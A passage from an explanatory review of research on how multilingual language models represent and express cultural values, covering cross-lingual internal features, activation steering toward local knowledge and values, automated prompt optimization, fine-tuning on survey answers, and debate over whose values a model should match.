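The researchers scaled the score so that a feature active in only one language gets 0 and a feature equally active in all five gets 1. In their 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end. The pattern was the same whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training text. It also appeared in a model trained on French, German, Arabic and Chinese with no English, so sharing concepts across languages doesn't require English as the common language. These models have only about 178 million parameters, but the researchers saw the same pattern in Llama 3.2 1B.

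### From internal English to values

Even a strong English signal in the middle layers wouldn't prove that a model has English speakers' values. A model answering a Hindi question in Hindi might pass close to the English word "wedding" in those layers and still describe an Indian wedding accurately. The logit lens shows which word is nearest to a concept, not what the model will say about it. Wendler and colleagues tested single words and left any effect on behavior to future work.

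A model trained without any English could learn values from Chinese conversations and express them in French, because it uses many of the same internal features for both languages. Shared features may therefore transfer opinions between languages as well as facts.

Some evidence suggests that a model's internal language and its values can change separately. Bayazit and colleagues expected instruction tuning to strengthen the English signal, but found little systematic change. Bhatia and colleagues found that the same kind of training quickly changed the positions models expressed. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would be to weaken the English signal inside one model and check whether its survey answers change.

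### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't use

The pumpkin example comes from a larger experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues. They wrote questions with two options, one American and one from another country. In Turkish, for instance, a question might ask which city the user most likely lives in, Chicago or Istanbul. Other questions covered names, food, traditions and laws. The languages were English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. The researchers measured the explicit-implicit gap as:

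gap = accuracy in English with "I live in Turkey" − accuracy in Turkish without it

The gap was smaller for the larger model in each family. It was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for Gemma 2 27B, and 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for Llama 3.1 70B.

The formula changes the language as well as the context, so a model that is poor at Turkish would have a large gap even if its knowledge of Turkey were no better in English. But this probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because in another test the gap shrank dramatically when the researchers put a single local word, such as a dish or a currency, before the question. One word can't improve a model's Turkish, so it must have brought out something the model had already learned.

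Failing to pick the local option is not always a mistake, since it is reasonable not to guess where a stranger lives. Without context, GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names.

Veselovsky and colleagues then tried to bring out the local knowledge without mentioning the country, by steering. They ran Gemma 2 9B on prompts with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", averaged the vectors from one layer for each kind of prompt, and subtracted one average from the other:

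v = average h (with country) − average h (without country)

While the model wrote its answer, they added this difference to its internal activity:

new h = h + αv

Here α sets the strength. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the local culture. The "universal" vector is the average of the other countries' vectors, so it contains nothing computed from the country being tested.

| Country | No context | Universal vector | Country's own vector | Country named in the prompt |
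|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 68.4 | 77.7 | 88.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 63.8 | 67.2 | 89.5 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 69.1 | 74.4 | 85.8 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 91.3 |
| United States | 59.9 | 66.4 | 74.3 | 89.5 |

On average, a country's own vector recovered 47% of the gain from naming the country, and the universal vector recovered 28%. Without context, Gemma scored fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing, even on the American questions in English. Its problem was more that it failed to settle on any country than that it strongly preferred America.

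The gains carried over well to other languages. A vector made from English prompts raised the Russian score to 77.6%, slightly higher than the vector made from translated prompts did. The gains carried over less evenly between tasks. A vector made only from questions about names raised accuracy on cities from 42.6% to 66.7%. On questions from CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge, it raised accuracy only from 75.2% to 76.9%, while naming the country raised it to 86.0%. The vector seems to work mainly as a hint about where the user is.

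Because one option was always American, the universal vector could also have represented "not the American option". The researchers checked this with questions whose options each came from a different culture, and saw a similar improvement.

Steering had milder side effects than naming the country. When Gemma wrote 30 versions of the same story in Turkish, their average similarity was 0.396 with no context, 0.411 with steering and 0.434 with the country named. GPT-4o also rated the steered stories as less stereotypical and more faithful to the culture than those with the country named. The study didn't ask people from the countries, who might disagree with these ratings.

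This is the main evidence that a model can have cultural knowledge without using it. Neither naming the country nor steering changes what the model has learned, so the extra correct answers must come from knowledge it already had. But the steering results come from one 2024 model, and answering two-option questions requires much less knowledge than giving advice.

### Steering towards a list of values

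Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, used steering to change values instead of facts. They targeted 12 Chinese social values, including harmony, patriotism, freedom and the rule of law. The Chinese government promotes this list, and the researchers took the topics for their dilemmas from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The list is therefore an official account of Chinese values, and the study doesn't compare it with what Chinese people say in surveys.

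Each dilemma has one option that upholds a value and one that conflicts with it. In one, the model plays the governor of a mountainous county, who can promote a resort that would help the economy but might damage the landscape. The tested option supports the resort in the name of local governments' freedom. When asked to rate from 0 to 4 how much this was like its own choice, Mistral 7B answered 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. The scoring treats a high number as support for freedom, although a model could just as well reject the resort for the sake of harmony, which the researchers define to include harmony with nature.

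They made a steering vector for each value from the difference between the two kinds of option. The table shows each model's score before steering, apparently rescaled to 0–100, and the change after steering.

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 89.0 (+5.6) | 93.7 (+3.2) | 90.2 (+6.0) | 89.6 (+6.7) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.0 (+2.4) | 89.0 (+1.8) | 91.8 (+0.3) | 87.3 (+0.4) |
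| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 (+4.5) | 88.5 (+4.1) | 87.0 (+5.5) | 81.7 (+18.1) |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 (+19.9) | 88.1 (+3.5) | 79.6 (+10.2) | 91.4 (+1.8) |

The average gain is 5.9 points, but two of the 16 results account for 40% of the total gain, and the largest model barely changed. The scores may also contain an error, because the study reports a 24.7-point gain for a rival method on Llama in Russian, which would put the model's score above 100.

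Steering had small side effects at the chosen strength. Qwen3 8B's accuracy on three groups of MMLU questions changed by −0.49 to +0.04 points. Stronger steering sharply lowered the value score itself.

Vectors made from Chinese text also raised scores in five other languages, and they helped on open-ended questions from FLAMES, a Chinese safety benchmark, and in five of seven categories of ValuePrism, an English dataset about values. But many of the rejected options involve things like nepotism, abuse of power or lazy government, so the vectors may carry over so well because they partly represent a general preference for behaving decently. Repeating the experiment with a vector for plain honesty would show how much of the gain is specifically Chinese.

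### Letting software write the prompt

Unlike steering, changing a prompt doesn't require access to a model's internals. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* tests whether software can write better cultural prompts than people. The researchers used DSPy, a programming framework that optimizes the wording of prompts. One model proposes instructions, the model under test uses them to answer the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, and the software keeps the wording that brings the answers closest to the countries' positions on the map.

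To check that the wording wasn't just fitted to particular countries, they optimized it on 80% of the countries and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every country had been in the test group. The table gives the average distance from a country for the best of the four setups, where lower is better.

| Model | No country named | Handwritten prompt | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
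| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Optimization beat the handwritten prompt for four of the five models but made Llama 3.3 worse. When a 1-billion-parameter model proposed the instructions, the same method did worse than the handwritten prompt for Gemma and GPT-OSS 20B. The match also got worse for some countries, even where the average improved.

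The gains carried over to new countries, but the experiment didn't test new kinds of question. The software optimized the instruction's wording for ten survey items, and the researchers scored it on the same ten, all in English. An instruction could score well by pushing the answers for most countries towards tradition and security, without improving the advice a user in Jordan would get.

### Fine-tuning on people's own answers

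Fine-tuning on material from a culture could supply missing knowledge as well as bring out what the model already knows, but the results so far are modest. Even when prompted in Arabic, AceGPT gave answers that matched Americans' answers slightly better than Egyptians'. Aya-101's Bengali results suggest that multilingual training also improved proverb scores. But these comparisons are between finished models, which differ in many other ways.

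Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled test of preference training, trying to teach models to favor each end of the two map dimensions, such as traditional or secular values. Standard methods worked poorly when the training answers came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models. The methods worked much better when one model was told to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. That instruction raised the share of answer sets containing a traditional response from 15% to 60%.

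They then used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries and released them for others to train on. In the experiment, they taught models a chosen value rather than a country's preferences, so the results can't show whether training on Indian people's choices would improve advice in Hindi, or whether any improvement would carry over to Bengali.

One risk is that a model will exaggerate whatever majority its training data contains. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned three models on survey answers from pairs of American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied each group's share from 0% to 100%. They measured:

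agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

On reworded versions of the training questions, the models agreed with the larger group more than its share of the data justified. A 70% share would have given an agreement of about 0.7 if the models had reflected the data. They also favoured the larger group on questions outside the training data, though less strongly. Having the models reason before answering reduced the exaggeration.

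The preferences were sometimes hard to remove. A second round of fine-tuning on balanced examples restored equal agreement, but a common form of preference optimization changed the preferences little. Smaller models trained on a biased model's output also picked up its preferences, even when that output contained no explicit opinion questions. The experiments didn't compare countries, but if national data has the same effect, a model trained on data from a country where 70% of people hold a view could express it almost every time.

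### What should a model match?

The remedies also have different goals. The DSPy experiment rewards a model for matching each country's average, while Xu and colleagues want a model to express the same values in every language. Zhang and colleagues want models that can serve people who disagree. A model that explained both sides of a question to a Jordanian user might meet Zhang and colleagues' goal but do badly on the other two tests.

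The best argument for matching the local majority is that a model always has some default, and in much of the world the present one suits only a minority of people. People in countries such as Jordan did not choose that default, whereas a national survey at least gives developers a public target that reflects local opinion and that outsiders can check. Matching the majority, like naming the country in a prompt, suits questions about manners better than personal decisions. The exaggeration found in fine-tuning could also remove minority views from the model's answers.

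A model that offers several views doesn't have to guess which group a user belongs to. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. A model that can offer both lets the user choose. But a grieving user may not want a list of options, and someone still has to decide which views to include.

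The argument for holding some values constant is that a person's basic protections shouldn't depend on the language they type in. A woman in Morocco who asks whether her husband may hit her should get the same answer in Arabic and French, regardless of survey results. Constant values are also easier to test, because developers know what the answer should be in every language. Some evidence suggests that they conflict with local adaptation. Ke Zhou and colleagues, cited in the DSPy paper, found that models less aligned with Western populations gave more culturally varied answers but were more likely to contradict human-rights principles.

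It is hard to decide whose values to hold constant. Many people would object to a model that steered Spanish speakers towards the Chinese government's list of values, and people elsewhere could object to American defaults for the same reason. A short list of protections against serious harm is easier to defend than a complete set of values, and it leaves room for local manners and different views on personal choices. But people would still have to agree on what to include, and some obvious candidates, such as the rights of women and gay people, are among the issues on which countries differ most.
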